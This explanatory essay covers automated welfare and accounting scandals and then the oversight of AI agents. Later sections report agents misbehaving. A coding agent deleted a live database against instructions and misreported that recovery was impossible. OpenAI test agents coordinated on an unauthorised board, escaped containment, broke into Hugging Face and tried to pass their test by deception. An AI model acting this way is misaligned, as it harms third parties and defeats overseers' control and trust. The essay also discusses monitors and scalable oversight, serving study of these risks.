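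Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over very small mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). From 2013 the office used a program that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The program took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority later ruled was unlawful discrimination. One couple's debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 as fines mounted, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though some of these families may have had other troubles.

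Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. By August 2015 it had flagged more than 50,000 potential frauds, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). MiDAS compared workers' claims with their employers' records, and sometimes spread three months of a worker's pay evenly over the weeks. Robodebt made the same mistake over a longer period. The agency could add a penalty of four times the disputed sum, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 might owe $10,000.

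MiDAS is the only one of the four with a well-documented error rate. In its first review, the state found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that this figure covered findings no person had reviewed. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018 that a larger review had found errors in 85 per cent of about 40,000 cases the computer decided alone, and in 44 per cent of about 22,600 cases that involved a person. The state auditor also found that fraud accusations were upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals, but people with a good case are more likely to appeal, so that figure is weaker evidence about accusations that weren't appealed.

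### Who had to prove what?

An agency that claims a debt or alleges a theft normally has to prove it. These agencies treated the computer's output, or a small error on a form, as enough proof, and left the accused to disprove the claim.

According to the royal commission on Robodebt, in a passage reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, officers had previously examined a person's file, talked to the person and used legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to contradict the tax figure themselves or face a debt, possibly with a 10 per cent penalty. They often needed payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the department could have compelled employers and banks to produce these documents. An officer's phone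 call might have taken ten minutes, but a former kitchen hand whose restaurant had closed might never find a payslip.

Making people prove that they owe nothing also hides errors. Suppose a department writes to 1,000 people, 400 of whom owe money. If 240 of the other 600 cannot find their payslips or never see the letter, the department records 640 debts, of which 240 (37.5 per cent) are false. If only 30 of those 240 people appeal, and all of them win, a manager who counts only successful appeals as errors will believe that fewer than 5 per cent of the 640 debts are wrong.

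In Michigan, the auditor found that in 2014 the unemployment agency had not given people accused of fraud proper notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People also cannot disprove an accusation without knowing what it is, and NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that Dutch parents lost their benefit without learning the reason.

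English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Most of the evidence that Horizon was faulty was in Fujitsu's records. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the Post Office's helpline 91 times about money that seemed to be missing. In 2007 he defended himself in court without a lawyer and lost. He had to pay about £26,000 for the supposed shortage and £321,000 for the Post Office's legal costs, which bankrupted him.

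Many subpostmasters remember helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having trouble. Like Vashti in Forster's story, they could not find out whether others had complained. Only the Post Office could count the unexplained shortages across its branches. There were hundreds, in branches that had balanced their books for years before Horizon arrived, and that pattern would have pointed to the software.

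### Why did nobody inside stop it?

Many junior staff could not check the computer's output. Michigan later acknowledged that nobody had checked its system's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). Dutch officials examined the applications with high risk scores, but the program did not show them why the scores were high. A legal right to a human decision would have done little for the parents who applied, because a person who knows only that a computer flagged a file may assume there is something to find, which is a form of automation bias.

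Other staff could see the errors but had no authority to act on them. Colleen Taylor, who worked on Robodebt cases, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to warn that the scheme was claiming money people did not owe, but it ran for almost three more years.

Her superiors had reasons not to look closely. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The judge who approved a second settlement, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the royal commission's account of how the plan was approved:

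- In late 2014, lawyers at the social services department warn that averaging may not fit the law, which requires officials to use people's actual fortnightly income.
- In February 2015, officials tell two ministers that the plan would need new legislation.
- By early March, the proposal for the Cabinet no longer mentions averaging. It says that no legislation is necessary and, falsely, that the way of assessing income will not change.
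- In May, the government adopts the plan in its budget.

Once the scheme was running, managers received regular evidence that it was unlawful. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases. Murphy wrote that the government should have followed these decisions or appealed to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone. Instead, it gave up the debts in those cases, did not appeal, and kept collecting the others.

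The Post Office had even more to lose by admitting a fault in Horizon, because it needed the system to run its branches and had used the data to convict people. The inquiry's chairman, Wyn Williams, found that senior staff knew about bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, told the Post Office that its expert witness had not disclosed bugs he knew about. The Post Office soon stopped most prosecutions but did not tell the people it had already convicted about Clarke's advice.

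Money and politics pushed the other two agencies in the same direction. Michigan's agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the financial crisis, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Dutch politicians had demanded tougher action after a gang defrauded the benefits system. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a parliamentary inquiry, described a merciless hunt for fraud in a hardened political climate. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in a March 2017 memo that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers set the memo aside.

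It is harder to establish what the managers knew. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that Australian ministers or senior officials had known Robodebt was unlawful, and he remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The royal commission then obtained thousands of documents that his court had not seen, which supported a new claim that five senior officials either knew the scheme was unlawful or recklessly ignored the possibility. The government settled that claim before trial, so no court has decided it. Beach nevertheless wrote that the people who devised and promoted the scheme had acted in "contumelious disregard of individual rights".

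### Would it have happened without computers?

Much of the evidence supports the objection that these were failures of policy and law, and that blaming the computers lets officials off too lightly. Only Horizon's errors came mainly from faulty software. Robodebt's software divided the cook's income correctly, but officials had chosen the rule that made the answer useless. Michigan's managers decided to accuse people without checking. Even at the Post Office, people had to decide to prosecute. Its chairman, Railton, said in *We apologise unreservedly* that "lots of people made choices over two decades".

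The Dutch scandal fits the objection best. Suppose a parent receives €10,000 in benefit and should have paid €1,000 of the childcare bill herself, but can prove only €900. A fair correction might take back a tenth of the benefit, or €1,000. The tax office demanded all €10,000 because it read the law as all or nothing, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. A clerk could have applied the same rule without a computer. The risk program helped the office choose which parents to investigate, but it did not make the office demand everything back.

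In Australia, though, automation took the department from looking into about 20,000 mismatches a year to sending out about that many letters a week by late 2016. If an officer needs four hours to check a case properly, 433,000 cases take about 1.7 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,000 people. A government could hire them, but the cost would reduce the savings, and a finance minister would probably ask how many real debts they were finding. The officers would also be phoning employers, and after a few dozen cases of cooks who had in fact stopped work in December, they would know that averaging did not work. By using Robodebt to avoid this work, the department also lost what the officers would have learned from it.

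The Horizon failures would have been hard to reproduce with paper records. A subpostmaster can find an entry she has written four times in her own ledger, but she could not see everything that had gone wrong inside Horizon, and a court was inclined to trust the system over her.

Michigan allows a rough comparison of automated and partly human decisions under the same policy. Decisions were wrong in 85 per cent of cases when the computer acted alone and in 44 per cent when a person took part. People may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much they helped. But the 44 per cent error rate shows that adding staff would not have fixed the policy. The agencies' aims and rules led them to accuse innocent people, and automation largely explains why those in Australia and Michigan accused so many.

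Better technology could also have prevented some of the harm. Australian employers now report each wage payment to the tax office electronically, so officials have less need to guess how a worker's income was spread over the year. Even the old matching program could have been useful if all it had done was send the cook's file to an officer.

### Who restored control?

Individual victories did not stop Robodebt. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, so the court did not have to rule on the method. Her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid had also brought a case for Deanna Amato, and they continued it after the department dropped most of Amato's debt. In November 2019, just after announcing that it would stop raising debts from averages alone, the government conceded in court that Amato's debt was invalid. A class action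 for everyone affected also began that month.

The subpostmasters took longer to clear their names. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in 2003 after disputing Horizon's figures, found others in the same position. *Computer Weekly* published several of their stories in 2009, and some members of Parliament took up their cause. Bates and 554 others then sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that the early version of Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing the shortages, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one day. Most of the other convictions stood until 2024. After millions of people watched *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a television drama about the case, Parliament passed a law that cancelled hundreds of convictions at once.

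In the Netherlands, Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, noticed that many families had been treated the same way. Members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking questions, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what they found. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In Michigan, a trade union and a legal charity sued, a law clinic at the state university collected cases, and the state auditor examined the system.

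Courts therefore deserve some of the credit, but they were also part of the problem. English judges and juries convicted subpostmasters for more than a decade, and Dutch judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule. They judged one person at a time, and each accused person seemed to have a poor excuse. The courts did better once lawyers, journalists or campaigners had put many cases side by side and somebody had forced the agency to hand over its internal documents.

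| System | From early warning to correction | Main compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Five years, from legal advice in late 2014 to November 2019 | A$112 million in 2021 and up to A$548.5 million in 2026, besides refunds |
| Horizon | Nearly 20 years, from the first complaints in about 2000 to December 2019 | £1.73 billion by 30 September 2026 |
| Dutch childcare benefit | At least two and a half years, from March 2017 to October 2019 | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent |
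| MiDAS | Less than two years, from October 2013 to August 2015 | $20 million |

The British payments are the largest. By the end of September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received money and 87 per cent of claims were settled, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The average is about £124,000, but many people accepted a fixed £75,000, and the government is setting up a review for those who think they took too little. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes a slow, adversarial process that has prolonged victims' suffering. Dutch parents made similar complaints in early 2024, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

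Michigan's $20 million settlement covers only people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. They number about 8,100 of the 40,000 accused, according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, which works out to an average of roughly $2,500 each before legal fees. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic accusations stopped.

In Australia, about 125,000 people will share A$475 million of the new settlement, or A$3,800 each on average before deductions. Those who choose a quick fixed payment get A$1,750 if the government took money from them under a Robodebt that was wrong or too large, or A$1,000 if it took nothing but they can show that the debt harmed them. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government of the scheme, which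 was meant to save money, at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include the A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts, much of which the government never collected. The refunds and the two settlements add up to about A$1.4 billion.

Refunding a debt with interest cannot undo a suicide, and the new settlement lets bereaved relatives claim for psychiatric illness when a Robodebt contributed to a death. Each claim needs individual assessment, and Beach's judgment puts the last of these payments at the end of July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped.

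## Can people supervise AI agents?

Robodebt made the same calculation hundreds of thousands of times, so a lawyer who understood the mistake in one case understood it in all of them. An AI agent, which carries out many steps towards a goal with little direction, may do something different each time, so a supervisor who finds out what went wrong in one job can't assume that the others failed in the same way.

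### No single output to check

A pharmacist who reviews recommended doses checks one number at a time. Suppose her hospital instead asks an agent to cut the pharmacy's costs. The agent reads contracts, writes to suppliers, changes the reordering rules and deletes old entries from the stock list, then reports a saving of 8 per cent. The saving may be real, but one of the deleted entries could be an antidote that the hospital needs once a year, and the pharmacist would find that out only by reading the agent's steps.

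If an agent gets each step of a 200-step job right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the other steps, it completes only 13 per cent of such jobs without an error (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). In practice, one error often leads to another. In a session that Yan and colleagues examined, a coding agent looked for a file in the wrong place, although an earlier search had located it. The agent later reported that some setup was missing, although it had already inspected code that contained that setup. Anyone who read only the agent's next actions might find them sensible, because they would follow from the false report.

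The agent's own summary can also be wrong. Yan and colleagues recount how a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. A user who believed the report would have given up on recoverable data.

Some jobs are much easier to supervise than others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that a computer can check a formal mathematical proof, while open-ended research requires either expensive review or a great deal of trust. A person can also discard a draft email but cannot take back a sent one. The paper calls it crucial to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many errors. The earlier calculation of review capacity gives an upper limit because it assumed that each action takes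 two minutes to judge, whereas judging step 150 of a long job may first require reading the previous 149.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents weaken people's ability to oversee them. An agent's user is usually also its supervisor. She wants her job finished, but she also has to approve actions, check results and foresee harm. The agent also produces plans, reasoning, tool commands and results faster than she can read them.

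Users therefore take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions save time, but developers can't tell from the plan alone whether the agent followed it.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor supervision could affect the agents, because developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. Suppose users approve 80 per cent of an agent's reports that mention doubts and 95 per cent of those that leave them out. If the developer counts approval as success, training will favour leaving out the doubts, and users will then have even less reason to look closely. This could happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility, and most of their evidence that oversight wears people down comes from other kinds of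 automation, chatbots and users' own accounts.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their view, including that users will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. People may well adapt by learning to click "approve" without reading.

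Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with others who think better explanations and records will solve the problem, but they say an explanation helps only a person who still has the attention and knowledge to assess it. Explanations can also be wrong, and a better screen does not make a person less tired at the end of a long session.

The most optimistic objection is that developers will align AI with people's intentions so reliably that nobody will need to supervise it. Mitchell and colleagues say this depends on advances that nobody has demonstrated. Training on users' ratings may not produce these advances, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when such answers make them less sceptical. This reply is weaker if a developer checks the ratings against an independent measure of good oversight, as Mitchell and colleagues would accept.

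Proposed remedies include asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, making people do some work without AI, and planting known errors to test whether reviewers notice. However, monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes.

### How closely do users look?

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

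The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures on user behaviour that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with about 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Many experienced users had replaced approving actions in advance with interrupting the agent when needed, or in Baum and Laux's terms, a gate with a switch.

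Anthropic thinks experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this explanation, but users may also interrupt because they have changed their minds, and the figures don't count the harmful steps users missed. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, includes the caveat that some users may just have been adjusting the default settings to their liking. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

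Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. This figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would do the same if only 3 per cent of the requests were bad. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them, so they were reading some of what it produced.

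Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test, in which it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one request in each person's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

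The testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. But they were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. An engineer protecting her employer's database would probably do better than 13.6 per cent. Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the results to justify changing it. The decline during a session is harder to attribute to the test conditions, and it supports what Mitchell and colleagues say about fatigue. It does not show that people lost any skill, since a break might have restored their attention.

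### What happened when code output doubled?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of it.

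The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase came from AI. Using AI multiplied output by about 1.5, according to an estimate that compared developers with colleagues in the same month.

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Combining these figures shows roughly what happened for every 100 changes that the company used to handle:

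| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

People commented on more changes than before, but only because there were more reviewers. A typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved without commenting about twice as many as before. The number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

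AI took over much of the reviewing that people stopped doing. Automated reviewers looked at about 84 per cent of changes by the end of the period, up from 19 per cent. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically, so part of the decline in human review came from a decision by managers, not from tired reviewers.

Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the figures do not show how many had stopped checking. The code did not obviously get worse. He and colleagues found that the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would probably reveal a sudden collapse in quality, but they could miss a fault that surfaces after two years, or a program that gradually becomes too unfamiliar for anyone to repair.

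The company had become less able to fall back on human review. To comment on 39 per cent of changes again without automated review, people would have to comment on 121 out of 310, almost twice as many as they were managing. Managers could easily overlook this because their target counted only completed changes. He and colleagues studied one company with unusually generous access to AI, so other companies may see smaller gains in output and less pressure on reviewers.

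### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and was relying on an isolated environment to contain them.

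OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in the test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them shared an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They were looking for the answers to the test. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

- Around 26 May. An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and sees agents reaching the internet when they should not.
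- 27 June. A security alert leads staff to the test. The staff on call advise that nobody needs to stop it.
- 5 July. After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over an internal service. OpenAI takes the service offline and tightens its controls.
- 7 July. OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. The next day, agents reach the internet.
- 11 to 13 July. Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
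- 16 July. Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. The next day, OpenAI contacts it as a customer to ask whether the incident has affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July. New alerts lead OpenAI's staff back to the test.
- 20 July. Staff find evidence that links their agents to the attack. OpenAI tells Hugging Face and begins shutting the test down.

Hugging Face therefore disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. OpenAI found this out nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Its staff needed only about a day to do so once they were investigating the alerts of 19 July, but the attack had ended almost a week earlier.

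As at Knight Capital, people received warnings while they still had time to act. On 27 June, OpenAI still had two weeks to stop the test before the break-in. Some staff had noticed the agents' behaviour, but nobody judged it serious enough to stop the test for good. In early July, the managers responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signs could have triggered a faster response. However, the warnings look clearer now than they were at the time, because the report leaves out alerts that came to nothing.

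To switch off an agent, people also need to know where every copy is. Stopping these agents took longer than deciding to stop them. OpenAI had reported most of the related models shut down by 23 July, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model involved. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

Much of this account comes from OpenAI. The company also brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings, including that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. The researchers had six days to reconstruct events. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover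 only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May, June and early July. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The incident suggests that even expert supervisors can be slow to respond effectively. Specialists at OpenAI, a leading AI company, were running a test they knew might be dangerous, and they still took almost eight weeks to get from the first observation to an effective response. The incident is poor evidence of how often agents escape supervision in ordinary use, because OpenAI had removed safeguards that its products have.

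### Could people still stop?

OpenAI could still halt its own work. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. After further incidents in September, it said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

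These decisions suggest that competition has not yet made stopping impossible. OpenAI gave up time and probably money while its rivals kept working. But customers could keep using its existing models, which made pausing easier. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks already rely on would be much harder. The pauses also came after the harm, and the September incidents show that the first pause had not solved the problem.

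### Can AI supervise AI?

If agents work too fast for people to check, other AI systems could check them instead, an approach researchers call scalable oversight. It could work because checking is often easier than doing. For example, checking a school timetable for clashes is easier than writing one. A trusted but weaker AI might therefore be able to supervise a stronger one. People could check a small system, use it to check a larger one, and continue upwards, but a mistake at any level may spread to all the levels above it.

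Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how well this would work in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had language models of different abilities compete in games where one side acts as the supervisor, and rated their abilities on a scale like the one used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent would expect to score about one point in 11 games. With a gap of that size between the supervisor and the system it supervised, the estimated chances of successful oversight were:

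| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---:|
| Debate, in which AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for hidden opponents | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw planted in computer code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The chances fell further as the gap widened. They were calculated from games, so they can't predict how often a real supervisor would fail, but they suggest that the kind of task matters a great deal. Even debate worked only about half the time, though it may be worth developing because it makes the stronger systems expose each other's mistakes.

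Results from a real product look much better, though they concern a simpler job. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic also tested an automated check it had built for Claude Code on the dangerous commands. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, and did not get worse as sessions got longer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then tested the check on deliberately difficult cases. It missed 12 per cent of them at first, and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it.

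Adding human review to the check would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped only from 937 to 943, because the testers refused just six of the 116 that the check allowed. They would have stopped about 16 if they had caught the same share of these as they did of all commands. The commands that the AI missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, although six is too few to be sure.

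An automatic check can also lead people to use agents more. In Anthropic's experiment, people let through 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands and the AI let through 11 per cent. If those rates held in ordinary use, replacing people with the AI would let more dangerous commands through only if agents issued more than about eight times as many of them (86.4 ÷ 11 = 7.9). Anthropic says business customers using the check complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, which is far below an eightfold increase, but a company that left hundreds of agents running overnight could exceed it.

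Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions with the automatic check. An AI graded the sessions. Users had also chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

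OpenAI reports a similar result from the Hugging Face incident. When it ran its products' automatic reviewer on some of the agents' past activity, the reviewer flagged many of their dangerous actions. This suggests the reviewer could have helped, but if it had also flagged thousands of harmless actions, its warnings might have been as easy to ignore as the alert of 27 June.

Automatic reviewers often rely partly on the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI's investigators found this useful because the agents had written openly about trying to pass the test by deception. But written reasoning has generally become a less dependable check. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its action, so a supervisor also needs to compare them with an independent record of what the model did.

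Anthropic made its automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps the following week. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. Claude Code also returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. The user may then have to judge an unusually risky job after hours of reviewing nothing, much like the plant operators Bainbridge described.

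## Could a whole society lose the ability to take decisions back?

A programmer who regrets letting an AI approve her agent's commands can change a setting and approve them herself. A country can't undo the automation of its hospitals, banks and ministries that easily, and each institution may be unable to go back unless the others do too. Several writers have argued that people could lose control of a whole society in this way, without a malfunction, an attack or anyone choosing it.

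### The argument from drift

The argument starts with handovers that make sense to the people who make them. A hospital automates its drug orders because the software makes fewer mistakes than the clerks, and its suppliers automate their sales for the same reason. If the clerks leave, the hospital can train new ones. But to order by hand, it also needs suppliers who can take orders by telephone, a bank that can make payments without software and a haulier that can plan routes without it.

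Suppose the hospital needs ten such organisations, and each has a 90 per cent chance of still being able to work by hand. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten can do so is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). If each organisation's chance is only 70 per cent, the probability is below 3 per cent. The hospital could therefore be unable to switch off its software even if it had kept all its own clerks.

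The best-known short statement of the argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 article for *Wired*. Joy condemned the murders but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski thought people might "drift into a position of such dependence" on machines that they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. He did not expect people to hand over power deliberately or machines to seize it. People would let machines decide more and more because the results were better, until the decisions needed to keep society running were too complex for any person to make. Turning the machines off would then "amount to suicide". Samuel Butler had earlier made much the same argument about steam-powered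 machines.

Kaczynski's passage doesn't explain why anyone would want to turn off machines that decide better than people. "What failure looks like" (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, gives one reason. Christiano expected machine learning to make people much better at reaching goals they can measure, while goals that are hard to measure fall behind. For example, a police force can count reported crimes more easily than actual crimes. If it tells an AI to reduce the number of reports, the AI may prevent burglaries, or it may make them harder to report. As such systems improve, people may find it harder to tell which has happened, because their information increasingly comes from systems that are also trying to improve the figures. Christiano also warned that training could produce systems that try to expand their own influence and later cause a sudden breakdown, which would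 be closer to a seizure of power than to drift.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was more concerned with what people would forget. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he pointed out that civilisation has survived only because each generation taught the next, which has taken about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning in total. If machines can store practical knowledge and also use it, people lose much of their reason to learn it. Russell called the result enfeeblement and thought it would be very hard to reverse. Bainbridge had made a similar point about plant operators, but a company that runs short of operators can hire from elsewhere, which would be impossible if people everywhere had stopped learning the trade.

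### Why do institutions serve people at all?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the argument furthest in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They give two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas, so they can't neglect people too badly without harming themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than the deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. If AI can fill all of these roles, institutions will no longer need people.

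Most people earn the money they spend by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. If AI does the work, less of the money will go to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want. Businesses will also face pressure to let AI make their decisions, since a firm that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Society could lose some of its ability to take decisions back before the AI is even available. For example, a student who expects software to read scans in ten years may decide not to become a radiologist. If many students do the same, hospitals will need the software even if it is worse than they had hoped.

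Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If the economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while people's income doubles from 60 to 120, people are richer, but their share of spending falls from 60 to 12 per cent, so they have less influence over what the economy produces. This relative loss becomes absolute if people can no longer afford what they need. For instance, if AI businesses bid up the price of land fivefold, a household with twice its old income can buy only 40 per cent as much land as before.

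Ideas have always needed people to spread them. Harmful ideas can last for centuries, but one that destroyed every community that adopted it would die out. If AI systems write, recommend and even read much of what circulates, an idea could spread without doing people any good. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now slip into the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models reproduce it so easily.

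Governments need citizens' taxes, and they need soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. Suppose a government raises 80 billion of its 100 billion in revenue from people's work. If it neglects the schools and people's earnings fall by a tenth, it loses 8 billion, or 8 per cent of its revenue. Then suppose taxes on AI companies bring in 380 billion and people's work brings in 20 billion. The same neglect costs 2 billion, or 0.5 per cent of revenue. People could still vote, but a government with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from ignoring them.

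Using one institution to repair another may only move the problem. A government could prevent poverty by taxing AI companies and paying everybody an income, but citizens would then depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Companies that profit from AI could also weaken the laws and attitudes that might have restrained them by spending some of the money on lobbying and advertising.

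People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual systems follow instructions would not be enough. They think this loss could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction, and they say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it.

### How good is the evidence for each premise?

- **Institutions serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.** History supports this. Markets have traded in slaves, and governments have murdered their own citizens.
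- **They serve people partly because they need them.** Kulveit and colleagues cite countries that live on oil money, whose governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and depend less on taxpayers. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in a 2011 study and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Rich countries also support pensioners who will never work again, although pensioners vote and most workers expect to become pensioners.
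- **AI can replace people in nearly all of these roles.** Nobody has shown this. Labour's share of American income stayed near 60 per cent through a century of mechanisation, because workers moved to tasks that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may be able to do the new tasks as well.
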